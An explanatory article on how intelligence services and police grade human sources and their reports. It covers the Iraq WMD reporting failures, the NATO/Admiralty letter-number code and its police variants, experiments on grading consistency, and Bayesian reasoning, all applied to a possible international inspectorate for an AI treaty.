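# Grading Informants and Validating Human Sources: Intelligence Methods and Their Use by an International AI Inspectorate

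## Informants, handlers and inspectors: the basic terms

Intelligence services, police forces and courts often have to decide whether to believe someone about something they cannot see for themselves, such as what a closed laboratory is building or where a gang keeps its guns. The person who gives the information is the source, whom police officers usually call an "informant" and intelligence officers usually call an "agent". The officer who recruits the source, meets them and tells them what to look for is the handler, or "case officer" in the intelligence services. Intelligence services call this work human intelligence, to distinguish it from intercepted messages and satellite photographs.

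An inspectorate is an international body that checks whether states comply with a treaty. The best-known is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and a treaty on advanced AI would probably need something similar. Inspectors visit sites and read what states declare. They also receive reports from employees and governments, but they run no agents of their own, so they lack most of the means a spy service has for judging claims.

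### The path of a report

In September 2002, six months before the invasion of Iraq, Britain's foreign intelligence service, SIS (also known as MI6), issued two reports about Iraqi production of chemical and biological agents. SIS withdrew both in July 2003. Later inquiries examined the episode in unusual detail, so it is a good case for studying where a report can go wrong.

Intelligence reporting normally begins with a meeting or message between source and handler. *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of British parliamentarians that oversees the services, describes how SIS then checks the information, consults experts if necessary and issues a written report. The report contains what the source said, an assessment of the source's reliability, and comments pointing to other intelligence that agrees or conflicts. Analysts combine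 the report with other material, and ministers read what the analysts write.

Information can be wrong before it reaches the handler, because the source often did not personally see what they are reporting. A source may quote a sub-source, who may be quoting a sub-source of their own, and each extra person in the chain can introduce a mistake or a lie. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for American officers, separates first-hand from second-hand "access", meaning a person's ability to get at the information. The British government's famous claim that Iraq could launch a chemical attack within 45 minutes came through a chain of this kind. According to BBC News' *Chilcot report*, which covers the findings of Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into the Iraq war, there were fears that the source had coached the sub-source, that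 the sub-source had made reports up, and that the source had misreported what the sub-source told him. The written report alone could not have shown which of these had happened.

*Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a volume of the Iraq Inquiry's Chilcot report, states that none of Britain's human sources had reliable first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons capabilities or Saddam Hussein's intentions.

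Handlers can also distort a source's account by mishearing it, tidying up hesitations or asking leading questions. Their career incentives matter too. The American commission on weapons intelligence criticised rewarding handlers for the number of sources they recruit, in conclusions reprinted in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005). Pressure from above can also reach sources, who then know which answer will be welcome. BBC News reports that on 17 February 2003 the chief of SIS, Sir Richard Dearlove, sent messages to the service's best sources in Iraq stressing the importance of "a major find in the next two weeks".

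An officer who does not run the source then has to grade the report. Many services and police forces use a letter for source reliability, which is about the person's record, and a number for information credibility, which is about how well the report fits with everything else. The officer needs technical help to judge credibility, and in September 2002 SIS cut itself off from some of that help. Dearlove told an official review that the service wanted to minimise knowledge that the source existed, and so the specialists of the Defence Intelligence Staff never saw the first report. Early in October someone questioned the second report's mention of glass containers, because chemical munitions do not typically use glass. The Iraq Inquiry notes that a popular film, *The Rock*, had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads or spheres.

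The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes assessments for British ministers, treated the first report as important confirmation of earlier reports that Iraq was producing such weapons. Lord Butler, who led the 2004 official review, concluded that withholding the first report from the specialists produced a stronger public claim than the intelligence justified. He also found that readers knew too little about the access and motives of key sources. Analysts who trust a source on one subject tend to trust the same source on the next. One of the main SIS sources on Iraq reported with authority on some matters but on others was "passing on what he had heard within his circle", according to the extracts from Butler in Fox News' *Raw Data*.

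Doubts about information may be lost before it reaches a decision-maker. Butler, in the edited text published as The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), found that the government's public dossier on Iraq omitted warnings in the JIC's papers. For example, the dossier left out the JIC's advice to ministers that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a uranium centrifuge.

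The withdrawal of a report has to follow the same route as the report itself, and this can go wrong. SIS did not tell the prime minister's office that the source of the September reports had been lying, according to BBC News, and it reissued reports from him in April 2003. After the war SIS interviewed the supposed sub-source, who denied having produced the information, according to the Iraq Inquiry. An officer then proposed writing to everyone who had received the reports. The officer remarked that there were unanswered questions about how the story could have been so wrong, "but that is not an issue for CX readers" (CX is SIS's name for its reports). It is hard to agree, because the people who had relied on the reports had every reason to want to know how the mistake had happened.

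### Kinds of source

Anyone checking a source needs to know whether the person has a track record, who they are, and whether anyone can question them. These are the usual answers for each kind of source, though individual cases vary a good deal.

| Kind of source | Track record | Known identity | Chance to ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Grows with each report that the service can check | Yes | Yes, though meetings may be rare and short |
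| Walk-in volunteer | None at first | Often withheld at first | Only after the service risks contact |
| Defector | Often none before arrival | Yes, if the stated identity is genuine | Yes, at length |
| Source shared by a liaison service | Perhaps, but the other service holds it | Often hidden | Usually only through the other service |
| Police informant | Often | Known to the handler, often hidden from others | Yes |
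| Anonymous tipster | None | No | No, unless the channel allows replies |
| Whistleblowing employee | Usually none as a source | Often known to the recipient | Usually, if the employee is willing |

A recruited agent is someone whom a service has persuaded to report to it, usually while staying in their job. A walk-in approaches the service first. The distinction is less clear than the names suggest. An internal study that the CIA (2019) declassified found that almost all of the agency's sources of strategic intelligence inside the Soviet Union and its allies between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. The agency then took charge of them and guided what they collected. Its officers liked to call this "development and recruitment", a phrase the study treats as flattering.

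A defector leaves their country and asks for protection elsewhere. Interviewers can then question the person for months, but the defector's access ends on the day they leave, and their information ages. Liaison services are foreign services that share their reports, and they often keep the source to themselves. In its 2004 conclusions on Iraq, which OnTheIssues reprints, the US Senate said that American agencies relied too heavily on defectors and foreign services, and that without direct access to many of these people it was "exceedingly difficult" to judge their credibility. The source code-named Curveball, whom Germany's service handled, is the notorious case.

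Police informants tend to come from the world they report on. Many want money or leniency, and a handler who has worked with one for years will know how often the tips have led to anything. When a tip is anonymous, the police know none of this and have only the content of the message to work with. A whistleblowing employee may have excellent first-hand access and a name that is easy to check against a staff list. Unlike a professional informant, the employee may never have reported anything before and may never do so again, so even an honest one may have no track record to consult.

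### Why false reports are false

An honest source can give a false report by misreading a document, repeating office rumour as fact, or describing equipment they do not understand. One of Butler's questions for validating a report, listed in The Independent, is whether the informant has "the right knowledge to understand" what he claims to report. An honest source who is mistaken will probably pass any test of sincerity, so the checker has to ask how the person knows.

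A source who exaggerates starts from something true. For example, a source who has heard of a research project might report a weapon, perhaps because the handler looked pleased last time. Butler asks about the "desire to please or impress" separately from the wish for money. Exaggeration is hard to detect because part of the story will prove true when someone checks it.

Some sources invent their reports. A service that pays for secrets gives people a reason to make them up, and a source who has run out of real information may be tempted to keep supplying something. Dearlove gave the September 2002 source's motives as "money and ideology", but many truthful agents have the same motives, so motive alone is little help in judging whether a source is truthful. Invented reports tend to be weak where the inventor lacked knowledge, and the glass containers look like an example.

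The last cause is an opponent who plants the report. The opponent may send someone to volunteer as a source, which intelligence officers call a dangle, or may feed false information to a source who believes it. Butler's questions rightly treat the two separately. The second kind is hard to detect because the source is sincere, has a good record and has real access. A dangle may hand over much true material in order to be believed. In 1964 CIA officers suspected that a Soviet diplomat in Paris was a dangle from the KGB, the Soviet security service. They proposed to accept what the KGB was "willing to sacrifice and sort the good from the bad". Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, doubted that he wanted to do this, since the agency had already spent months doing the same with another source.

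### Believing a false source and rejecting a true one

A checker can go wrong by believing a false source or by rejecting a true one. With a given amount of evidence, making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. The CIA's dealings with Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, show why.

In January 1977 a stranger walked up to the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station and handed him a note asking for a confidential meeting. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, uses the agency's own files to describe what followed. The KGB regularly ran dangles, or fake volunteers, to identify CIA officers and expel them, so headquarters forbade any reply. The man came back twice in February and again in May. In December he sent two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters found them highly interesting but not likely to do "grave damage"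 to the Soviet Union, which seems to have been the standard for taking the risk, and it again refused to allow a reply.

That standard presumably assumed that the KGB would give away small secrets to make a dangle convincing, but not a large one. It is a sensible way to keep dangles out, but it also keeps out any genuine volunteer who is too careful to hand his best material to a stranger through a car window. Tolkachev wrote that he was caught in a "vicious circle" because he was afraid to identify himself on paper, and the Americans were afraid to meet someone who had not identified himself.

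He got round it by giving his telephone number in pieces. He put most of the digits in a note, then stood at a bus stop at an agreed time holding two pieces of plywood with the last two written on them. The first meeting took place on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his approach at the petrol station. If he had given up, the CIA would have unknowingly missed information that American military representatives later said had saved them up to five years of research and development time.

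The caution was justified, though, because almost all of the CIA's supposed agents in Cuba and East Germany turned out to be working for the other side. But suspicion can also go so far that no evidence can dispel it. During the 1960s a group of CIA officers came to believe that Soviet defectors and volunteers were part of one grand KGB deception, a theory that colleagues nicknamed the "Monster Plot". One defector they distrusted, the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko, suggested recruiting two Soviet diplomats who were old friends of his. The CIA had independent information that both might be open to an approach, but the suspicious officers took this confirmation as a sign that the KGB was offering the two men.

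A service ordinarily tests a source by corroboration, which is support from information that does not come from that source. If every source may belong to the same plot, none can be assumed independent, and corroboration stops working. The CIA eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine, but Tennent Bagley, one of his chief accusers, was still arguing the opposite in a book decades later. The Washington Times (2007), in its review of the book, pointed readers to a strong rebuttal by the CIA officer Richards Heuer, who had read the entire file.

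A service may discover that it believed a false source, as Britain and the United States did in Iraq, but it rarely learns what it lost by turning away a true one. According to the CIA study, "nobody knows" how many more Soviet agents and defectors the agency might have gained with better handling.

Simple rules involve the same trade-off. After Iraq, many commentators wanted to distrust anything that came from a single source. The Intelligence and Security Committee objected that other intelligence had not supported much of the reporting from Oleg Gordievsky and Vasili Mitrokhin, both from the KGB, and from Vladimir Pasechnik, who reported on Russian biological weapons. All three were among the most valuable agents Britain ever had, and a strict demand for a second source would have excluded much of their reporting. A service can reduce both errors together only by getting more evidence,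 through further meetings, checkable details or independent information, which takes time and may endanger the source.

### What reaches an inspectorate

Butler noted that national intelligence can support inspection and verification regimes. By the time a government's report reaches an inspectorate, the government's own officers have already met the source, written up the account and graded it. They may refuse to say who the source is or how they know. The government may also have a quarrel with the accused state, so the inspectorate has to consider whether the government planted the report it is vouching for.

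When an employee reports to the inspectorate, inspectors may be able to speak to the witness directly, which is a great advantage, but no handler has spent years with this person and no officer has graded earlier reports. If the inspectors believe a false report, they accuse a state that has complied, and perhaps lose goodwill they will need for the next inspection. If they reject a true one, the violation continues, and the employee may have risked a career or worse for nothing.

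## The two-axis grading code and how consistently people use it

Under the NATO grading code, an employee who has never reported before would get the letter F. The F means there is no record to go on and is not a criticism of the employee.

The code uses the letters A to F for source reliability and the numbers 1 to 6 for information credibility. A B2 report, for example, comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. People often call it the Admiralty code, because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised it during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited its director, Admiral John Godfrey, according to *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an encyclopedia article. The US Army adopted the code, and police forces wrote their own versions. In computer security, *Admiralty Scale*, a file of machine-readable tags, lets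 software attach the same letters and numbers to shared information.

The code uses two marks because an honest source can be mistaken and a known liar can tell the truth. It also solves the problem that readers of a report often may not know who supplied it. HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, the British tax authority's guidance on the police version, lists this as one of its uses.

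### The definitions

The 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* labels the twelve grades but does not define them. An older NATO agreement, STANAG 2511 of January 2003, did define them, and Dragos, a researcher, posted its text for a working group. The tables below give the 2003 labels and paraphrase the definitions.

| Letter | Label | Meaning in the 2003 agreement |
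|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source whom users can depend on with confidence |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, though some doubt remains in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past, and deserving some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past, and unworthy of any confidence |
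| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used in the past |

| Number | Label | Meaning in the 2003 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent, but earlier reports make the information likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a better grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
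| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing is known that would allow a comparison |

The "target" is the person, group or state that the intelligence is about. The 2016 edition changed the label for 1 to "completely credible" and replaced "source" with "collection capability", so that the letters can also cover a camera or a radar. Both texts tell officers to choose the letter and the number independently, so that a good source does not raise the grade of a weak report.

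### Grading four reports

Suppose an intelligence service is watching a factory that may be making missiles in breach of a treaty. An officer grades the four invented reports below using the 2003 definitions.

A clerk at a port has sent fourteen reports over three years. The service was able to check ten of them, and eight were right. He now reports that a ship will unload machine tools for the factory next week. The officer first grades the clerk, whose record of success with some mistakes fits B better than A. The officer then grades the claim separately. Two earlier reports of an order for the same tools give it some support, but all three reports may come from one shipping agent. The officer cannot grade the claim 1 without being sure that the sources are independent. It still looks likely, so the grade is B2.

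An engineer inside the factory has reported for eight years and has never been wrong on anything the service could check, so her letter is A. She now says that production stopped in March, but satellite photographs from April show new missiles leaving by rail. The photographs contradict her report, which makes the number 5 and the grade A5. If an officer let her record influence the number and wrote A3, readers might never notice the conflict. The A5 should prompt someone to ask whether the engineer has moved to another building, or whether the authorities have discovered her and begun feeding her false information. Her letter stays at A until the service knows the answer.

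A dealer who has twice sold the service forged documents offers the location of a storage site. His reliability is graded E. A month earlier, an unconnected source in another country described the same site. If the officer is certain that the dealer's story did not start with that other source, the information is graded 1. A source graded E can supply information graded 1 because a liar who needs money has good reason to sell something true when he has it. If a newspaper has already printed the other source's account, the dealer may have read it there, and the information should be graded 2 instead.

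Finally, a woman whom nobody in the service has met walks into an embassy and says that the factory has added a night shift. Her letter has to be F, however persuasive she is, because A to E are for people the service has used before. If she has brought her staff pass, the service should check it as evidence of her identity and access, but a B based on it would lead readers to think she had a history of accurate reports. Tolkachev, the radar engineer who spent almost two years trying to reach the CIA, would have been an F throughout. Nothing confirms or contradicts her claim about the night shift, so her report is graded F3. If she had described an unknown site in a region the service had never studied, the grade would have been F6.

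The definitions don't specify how many good reports a source needs to move from F to another letter. C seems to be the natural next grade, since it covers people the service has used "occasionally". The letter therefore combines how often a source has been right with how often anyone has checked, so a source with two reports, both correct, could reasonably get the same C as a source with a long and mediocre record.

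### Other versions

| Version | Grades for the source | A new source gets | Grades for the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | A to F | F | 1 to 6 |
| US Army field manual | A to F | F | 1 to 6 |
| British police, older "5x5x5" | A to E | E | 1 to 5 |
| British police, newer "3x5x2" | 1 to 3 | 2 | A to E |
| Europol "4x4" | A, B, C and X | X | 1 to 4 |

The US Army's manual for human intelligence, Field Manual 2-22.3, uses the same grid as NATO, but its A grade requires "no doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" as well as a history of complete reliability. The officer therefore has to judge the person as well as the record, which brings back some of the impressions that the 2003 NATO definitions keep out. The middle of the scale is vague. C and D sources have both given valid information in the past, and they differ only in whether the officer has "doubts"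 or "significant doubts" about them.

Police versions changed the second axis more deeply. In the British 5x5x5 code, a 2 means that the source knows the information personally but the officer does not. A 3 means that the source does not know it personally but something else corroborates it. Unlike NATO's numbers, this separates an eyewitness from someone repeating a rumour. However, the officer often has only the source's word for having been there. A source who skilfully invents a first-hand account gets a 2, unless the officer suspects a lie and gives a 5, "suspected to be false or malicious". The last 5 in the name refers to the five codes for who may see the report.

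British police moved to the 3x5x2 code in the mid-2010s. Officers now grade a source as reliable, untested or not reliable. They grade information as known directly to the source, known indirectly but corroborated, known indirectly, not known, or suspected to be false. Two sharing codes, with and without conditions, replaced the earlier five. The change gives officers fewer fine distinctions to get wrong, but it puts sources who are always right in the same grade as those who are mostly right.

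Europol, the European Union's police agency, receives information from many national forces, and its 4x4 code is now part of EU law, in the Europol Regulation of 2016. A is for sources who are beyond doubt or have been right in every instance, B for those who have mostly been reliable, C for those who have mostly been unreliable, and X for those the sender cannot assess. The four numbers resemble the old British ones without the grade for suspected lies. Because X does not follow C in the alphabet, an unassessed source is probably harder to mistake for the worst one, which seems a real advantage.

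Anyone who moves reports between these systems has to translate the grades. In the NATO code, an E4 report is doubtful and comes from an unreliable source. In the British 5x5x5 code, E4 means an untested source and information that nobody can judge, which is roughly NATO's F6. The label for a 1 also varies. The tags in *Admiralty Scale* use the older "confirmed by other sources", which refers to corroboration, while NATO now uses "completely credible", which only requires that the information be believed.

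### How officers assign grades

The earliest good evidence comes from a US Army field exercise, which Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises their results. Officers gave both grades to fewer than half of the reports. Among those with both, 87% fell on the diagonal, where letter and number match in rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6). B2 alone, one of 36 possible combinations, made up 74%.

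In a follow-up, Baker and Mace gave reports to officers on an intelligence course and compared their grades with the school's official answers. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15% of the time, and their numbers differed about half the time. Baker and Mace then tried a flow chart of simple questions that led the officer to a grade, but it did not help.

Miron, Patten and Halpin found in 1978 that people who assign grades may use the letter as a cue for the number, but not the number as a cue for the letter. That would produce the diagonal. Using the letter this way is somewhat reasonable, because, as Samet pointed out, when an officer knows only who sent a report, the source's past accuracy is the best guide to whether the report is true. But a reader who sees B2 may think there are two separate reasons to believe the report, a good source and a good fit with other information,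 when the officer had only the first reason and recorded it twice.

### How readers interpret them

Samet studied what the grades mean to the people who read them. His subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, 21 of whom had used the scales before. They did the same paper exercises twice, two weeks apart, and could consult the Army's grading instructions during most of them.

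In one exercise, the 37 captains compared 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report said the enemy would attack camp X and the other said camp Y. One had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain mostly followed the letter in both sessions.

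In another exercise, the captains estimated the probability of an attack given each grade. Their average estimates were 96% for A1, 81% for B2 and 14% for E5. They gave 38% for an A5 report, like the engineer's, and roughly 75% for an E1 report, like the dealer's. Dropping two letters lowered the estimate about as much as dropping one number. It makes sense for the number to count for more, because it is supposed to take in everything known about the claim, while the letter covers only the person who made it.

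The captains agreed closely on the order of the grades. Samet compared every pair of captains' rankings and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The captains agreed much less about the probability each grade implied. When asked about the labels one at a time, some took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that the report was true and others 80%, and their answers for "possibly true" covered the same range. So if an officer writes C3 to mean "slightly better than a coin toss", a reader may act on it as a strong lead.

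Individual captains gave fairly stable answers from one session to the next, but their answers were less consistent across exercises. For example, a captain who had picked the A3 report over the C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the two answers either conflicted or could not be compared because the captain had given both reports the same probability. The great majority of captains contradicted themselves at least sometimes.

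Only 10 of the 37 officers treated the letter and the number as independent, although the instructions in front of them required it. The other 27 expected good letters to go with good numbers, and expected an F source to bring bad information. They thought a report from a source nobody could judge was more than twice as likely to be a 5 as a 1 (21% against 9%). The code uses F for a source without a record, but most of these officers seem to have treated it as a sign of a bad record. An inspectorate whose witnesses were nearly all first-time sources would have reason to worry about that.

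These numbers probably overstate slightly how consistently officers use the code. Of the 49 officers who took part in both sessions, Samet excluded 12 because at least some of their answers formed no coherent pattern.

### Do mismatched grades confuse people?

In two small experiments with 57 participants in total, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) tested how consistently intelligence analysts interpret grades. The analysts estimated how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and later estimated it again for the same grade. Their two estimates were closer together when the grade's two ratings matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1.

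Two larger experiments have since undermined that result. The first tested 74 analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, and the second tested 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades without any report attached and rated them on sliders from 0 to 100 for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and likelihood of use. They rated each grade twice on every scale except trustworthiness. Both groups rated partial mismatches such as A3 and C1 most consistently, and the analysts rated perfect matches least consistently.

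The disagreement is mostly about how to score inconsistency. People put A1 near the top of a scale and E5 near the bottom, and the 2023 scoring rule tends to find smaller errors near the ends. The later experiments used a rule that slightly penalizes extreme ratings. When the researchers applied it to the 2023 data, the average error was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.20 for the grades in between. The gap between 0.30 and 0.23 could easily be chance. A narrower analysis avoided the scoring problem by comparing C3 with A5 and E1, which people place at similar points on the scale. People rated C3 more consistently than E1, but not clearly more consistently than A5. Mismatched grades may still be harder to judge, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

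The 74 analysts also gave the letter more weight than Samet's captains had. They thought E1 slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but showed no preference in the two milder mismatches. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they leaned towards the better source every time. One reason may be that the label for 1 had changed. Samet's captains saw "confirmed by other sources", which gives a reader a concrete reason to believe the information, whereas the analysts saw "completely credible".

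Professional analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar answers, so intelligence training does not seem to change much about how people read the code. There is also some evidence that people who were erratic about one type of grade were erratic about others, especially among the analysts, which suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from the reader.

None of these experiments checked whether B2 reports turn out to be true more often than C3 reports, which is what a user of the code would most like to know. The participants also mostly judged grades alone, whereas a working analyst has the report to read too, which might help or hurt. In two other studies, analysts who received new information about a source's reliability seemed less likely to change their judgement much when they had a lot of material in front of them.

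### Faults in the scales

Samet thought the scales were at fault for problems with the code, but more than four in five of his captains blamed the officers. Better training might fix sloppy grading, but Irwin and Mandel (2019) also fault the scales, arguing in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* that the current methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". An officer's personal guess comes out as a grade such as B2, which looks like a measurement. Several features of the definitions make this worse.

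The most obvious problem is that words such as "usually" and "fairly" have no agreed numerical meaning. NATO already has a way to fix this, because a few pages after the grading scales its doctrine assigns percentages to the words analysts use in their final assessments. "Likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. The doctrine gives no such range for the grade "probably true".

The number scale also measures two different things. In the 2003 definitions, a 1 or a 2 depends on whether other sources support the report, while a 3, 4 or 5 depends on how well it fits the target's known behaviour. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other on something very improbable. The scale doesn't settle this, because such a report qualifies as both a 1 and a 5. Read literally, the 2003 definition of a 1 requires only that the new information come from someone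 else, not that the sources agree.

Fit with known behaviour is also a dangerous test because it can give true reports of change low grades. If the factory had made tractors for thirty years and then switched to missiles, the first true report of the switch would conflict with the established pattern. A conscientious officer would give it a 4 or a 5, among the worst grades, though it would be the most valuable report the service ever received about that factory. The 2003 agreement reserves a 6 for information with no basis for comparison, but a long peaceful history provides a misleading basis. The US Army manual even counts the absence of other information on a subject among the marks of a doubtful report. By contrast, a source who invents reports can get a 3 by reading the newspapers and staying close to what everyone already believes.

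The reliability letter also doesn't show what access a source had to the information, because it rates the person and stays the same from subject to subject. The SIS source who reported on Iraq with authority about some things and passed on his circle's talk about others would have had one letter for both. NATO now says analysts should consider access, but the grade has no place to record it, so a reader who has only the grade cannot tell whether anyone did. Samet suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for different kinds of information from the same source, which would help with a long-serving agent but not with someone who reports once.

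A less obvious problem arises when the analyst combines reports. The number already reflects other information, so an analyst who treats a 2 as new support for that information is reasoning in a circle. Suppose five reports say that the factory is making missiles, and a sixth gets a 2 because it agrees with them. The sixth report may be worth something, but its grade is based partly on the other five.

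### Keeping the code or replacing it

The code does have strengths. It is short, it protects the source's name, and officers in different countries already know it. Samet's captains agreed closely about which grades were better than others, and that ordering is enough for someone with fifty reports and time to read ten. The two characters also keep information that a single figure would lose. The captains thought an A5 report and an E3 report about equally likely to be true, at 38% and 40%, but a sensible service would treat them quite differently. Unlike an E3, where a known liar has said something unremarkable, an A5 means that a trusted agent has contradicted good evidence, and the contradiction should be investigated that day.

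Samet nevertheless proposed replacing the two marks with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including who sent it. The service would still keep a running score for each source to help manage them. He thought nearly everyone would understand a probability of 70% in the same way, and he cited NATO analysts who had argued in 1970 that numbers would be understood across languages and suit computers. He also wanted a finer scale than five usable grades. When the British police simplified their code four decades later, they instead cut the source grades from five to three.

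The numbers Samet proposed are useful only if the officers assigning them are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the reports an officer puts at 70% should prove true. He expected "formidable problems" with calibration and suggested training in which officers learn how their earlier estimates turned out. That works for reports that can soon be checked, such as a warning of an attack tomorrow, but much less well for claims about a secret programme that may stay secret for decades. Of his 37 captains, 21 wanted a single scale and 16 did not, and only 11 wanted a new scale made of numbers alone.

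Others would keep some structure but change what officers judge. Icard (2023) proposes a grid of nine cells, in which the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content is true, indeterminate or false. A cell such as "honest source, false content" describes a recognisable situation, a sincere mistake, and gives the reader some idea of what to do next. But officers would hardly need the grid if they already knew whether the source was honest and the content true, and nobody knows either when the report arrives.

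Irwin and Mandel want to replace rigid, all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines that suit the context, and they have drawn up questions that an analyst could routinely ask about a piece of information. This looks like the best remedy for the code's lack of a letter for access, because an officer can simply ask "how does the source know this?" But written answers take up more space than a two-character grade, so busy readers may skip them. Mandel and Irwin have also suggested combining judgements from many people, which ought to cancel out some of the individual quirks that the experiments found. That is hard to do with the most sensitive reports, which few people are allowed to see.

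A service could also grade each report by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if its claim were true than if it were false. This ratio leaves out what the service already believed, so a report would not get a lower grade just for being surprising. Nobody has yet run a good trial comparing any of these replacements with the old code on reports whose truth later became known, so an organisation that switched today would be relying on arguments rather than trial results.

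## How much a report should change a belief

Suppose an inspectorate watches a thousand sites and expects about a hundred of them to be in breach of the treaty. Before it receives any reports about a particular site, the probability of a breach there is about 10%. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior.

An employee at one site then reports a breach. Assume that such an employee would report a real breach 60% of the time, and would report one that had not happened 10% of the time, out of error or spite. If every site had such an employee, the inspectorate would receive 60 true reports from the hundred sites in breach and 90 false ones from the nine hundred others. The probability that this report is true is therefore 60 out of 150, or 40%.

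Bayes' rule, which bears the name of an eighteenth-century English clergyman, gets there in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 6 to 9, which is again a probability of 40%. This is the posterior, the probability after the report.

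The employee is a fairly good source, but the report is still more likely to be false than true, because breaches are rare and the many sites without one produce a lot of false alarms. If the employee had said nothing, that would also have been evidence, and the probability of a breach would have dropped from 10% to about 5%.

### What the letter and the number approximate

The NATO code's two marks roughly correspond to the two quantities on the right of the rule. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how services use human sources, treats source reliability as the likelihood of the report and information credibility as the prior. He complains that the code lists the two without multiplying them, so a reader given a B4 has to combine them by instinct. He blames some famous failures on analysts who used one and neglected the other. In 1973 Israeli intelligence held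 to its prior and ignored human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack. Before the Iraq war, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible such laboratories were.

The correspondence is loose, though, because the number also reflects support from other sources, and the letter mostly records past accuracy, which depends partly on the subject. The employee above is right in only 40% of reports about breaches, which would earn a D. If the same employee reported, with the same 60% and 10% rates, on something that is true half the time, such as whether a delivery had arrived, 86% of the reports would be right and the letter would probably be a B. An opponent can exploit this, as Tucker describes, by supplying many true but trivial reports and then one damaging lie.

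### Five things that can be wrong with a source

An officer has to estimate the 60% and the 10% from what is known about the person. David Schum of George Mason University and Jon Morris of the CIA published a scheme for doing this in 2007. The blog post *Evaluating HUMINT Source Reliability* (2008) summarises it as four groups of questions, about the source's competence, truthfulness, objectivity and quality of observation. Schum's earlier paper *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* divides competence into access and understanding, which makes five parts.

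Schum took the last three from an old philosophical account of knowledge as justified true belief. When a woman says she saw something, he asks whether she believes what she is saying, whether her belief comes from what she saw or from what she expected or wanted to see, and how good her view was. He searched more than fifty legal treatises and found 24 questions that lawyers ask to attack or support a witness's credibility, all of which fitted under one or more of these three headings.

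Each weakness lowers the likelihood ratio by making the source miss real breaches, raise false alarms, or both. The figures below are invented, and every row uses a 10% prior.

| Weakness | Would report a real breach | Would report a breach that is not there | Ratio | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Access: works in another building and hears only gossip | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
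| Understanding: cannot tell a permitted test from a banned one | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Truthfulness: wants a reward and sometimes invents things | 70% | 35% | 2 | 18% |
| Objectivity: is convinced that the employer cheats | 65% | 26% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Observation: saw the equipment briefly in poor light | 45% | 15% | 3 | 25% |

The greedy source reports more real breaches than the good one, but its reports are worth much less because its false alarms increase by a larger factor. Even a small increase in false alarms matters a great deal when they are rare. Taking ten points off the first column of the top row would lower the ratio from 6 to 5, but adding ten points to the second column would lower it to 3. An officer with an hour to assess a source should probably use most of it to examine how the source might come to report something false.

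Schum complained that intelligence documents often argue that "we can believe what X told us because he had good access". But someone with perfect access can still lie, or see what they hoped to see. *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2013), a paper about software for analysts, describes a second mistake, checking whether the source is truthful and ignoring the other parts of credibility.

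Tucker would drop understanding from the list, because people can pass on information they do not understand or even believe. He imagines a mole who tricks an innocent colleague into carrying true secrets to the other side by making the colleague think they are false. He is right about sources who only carry something, such as a clerk who photographs a document. But an employee who says "this is a banned experiment" is giving an interpretation, and its reliability depends on how well the employee understands the experiment.

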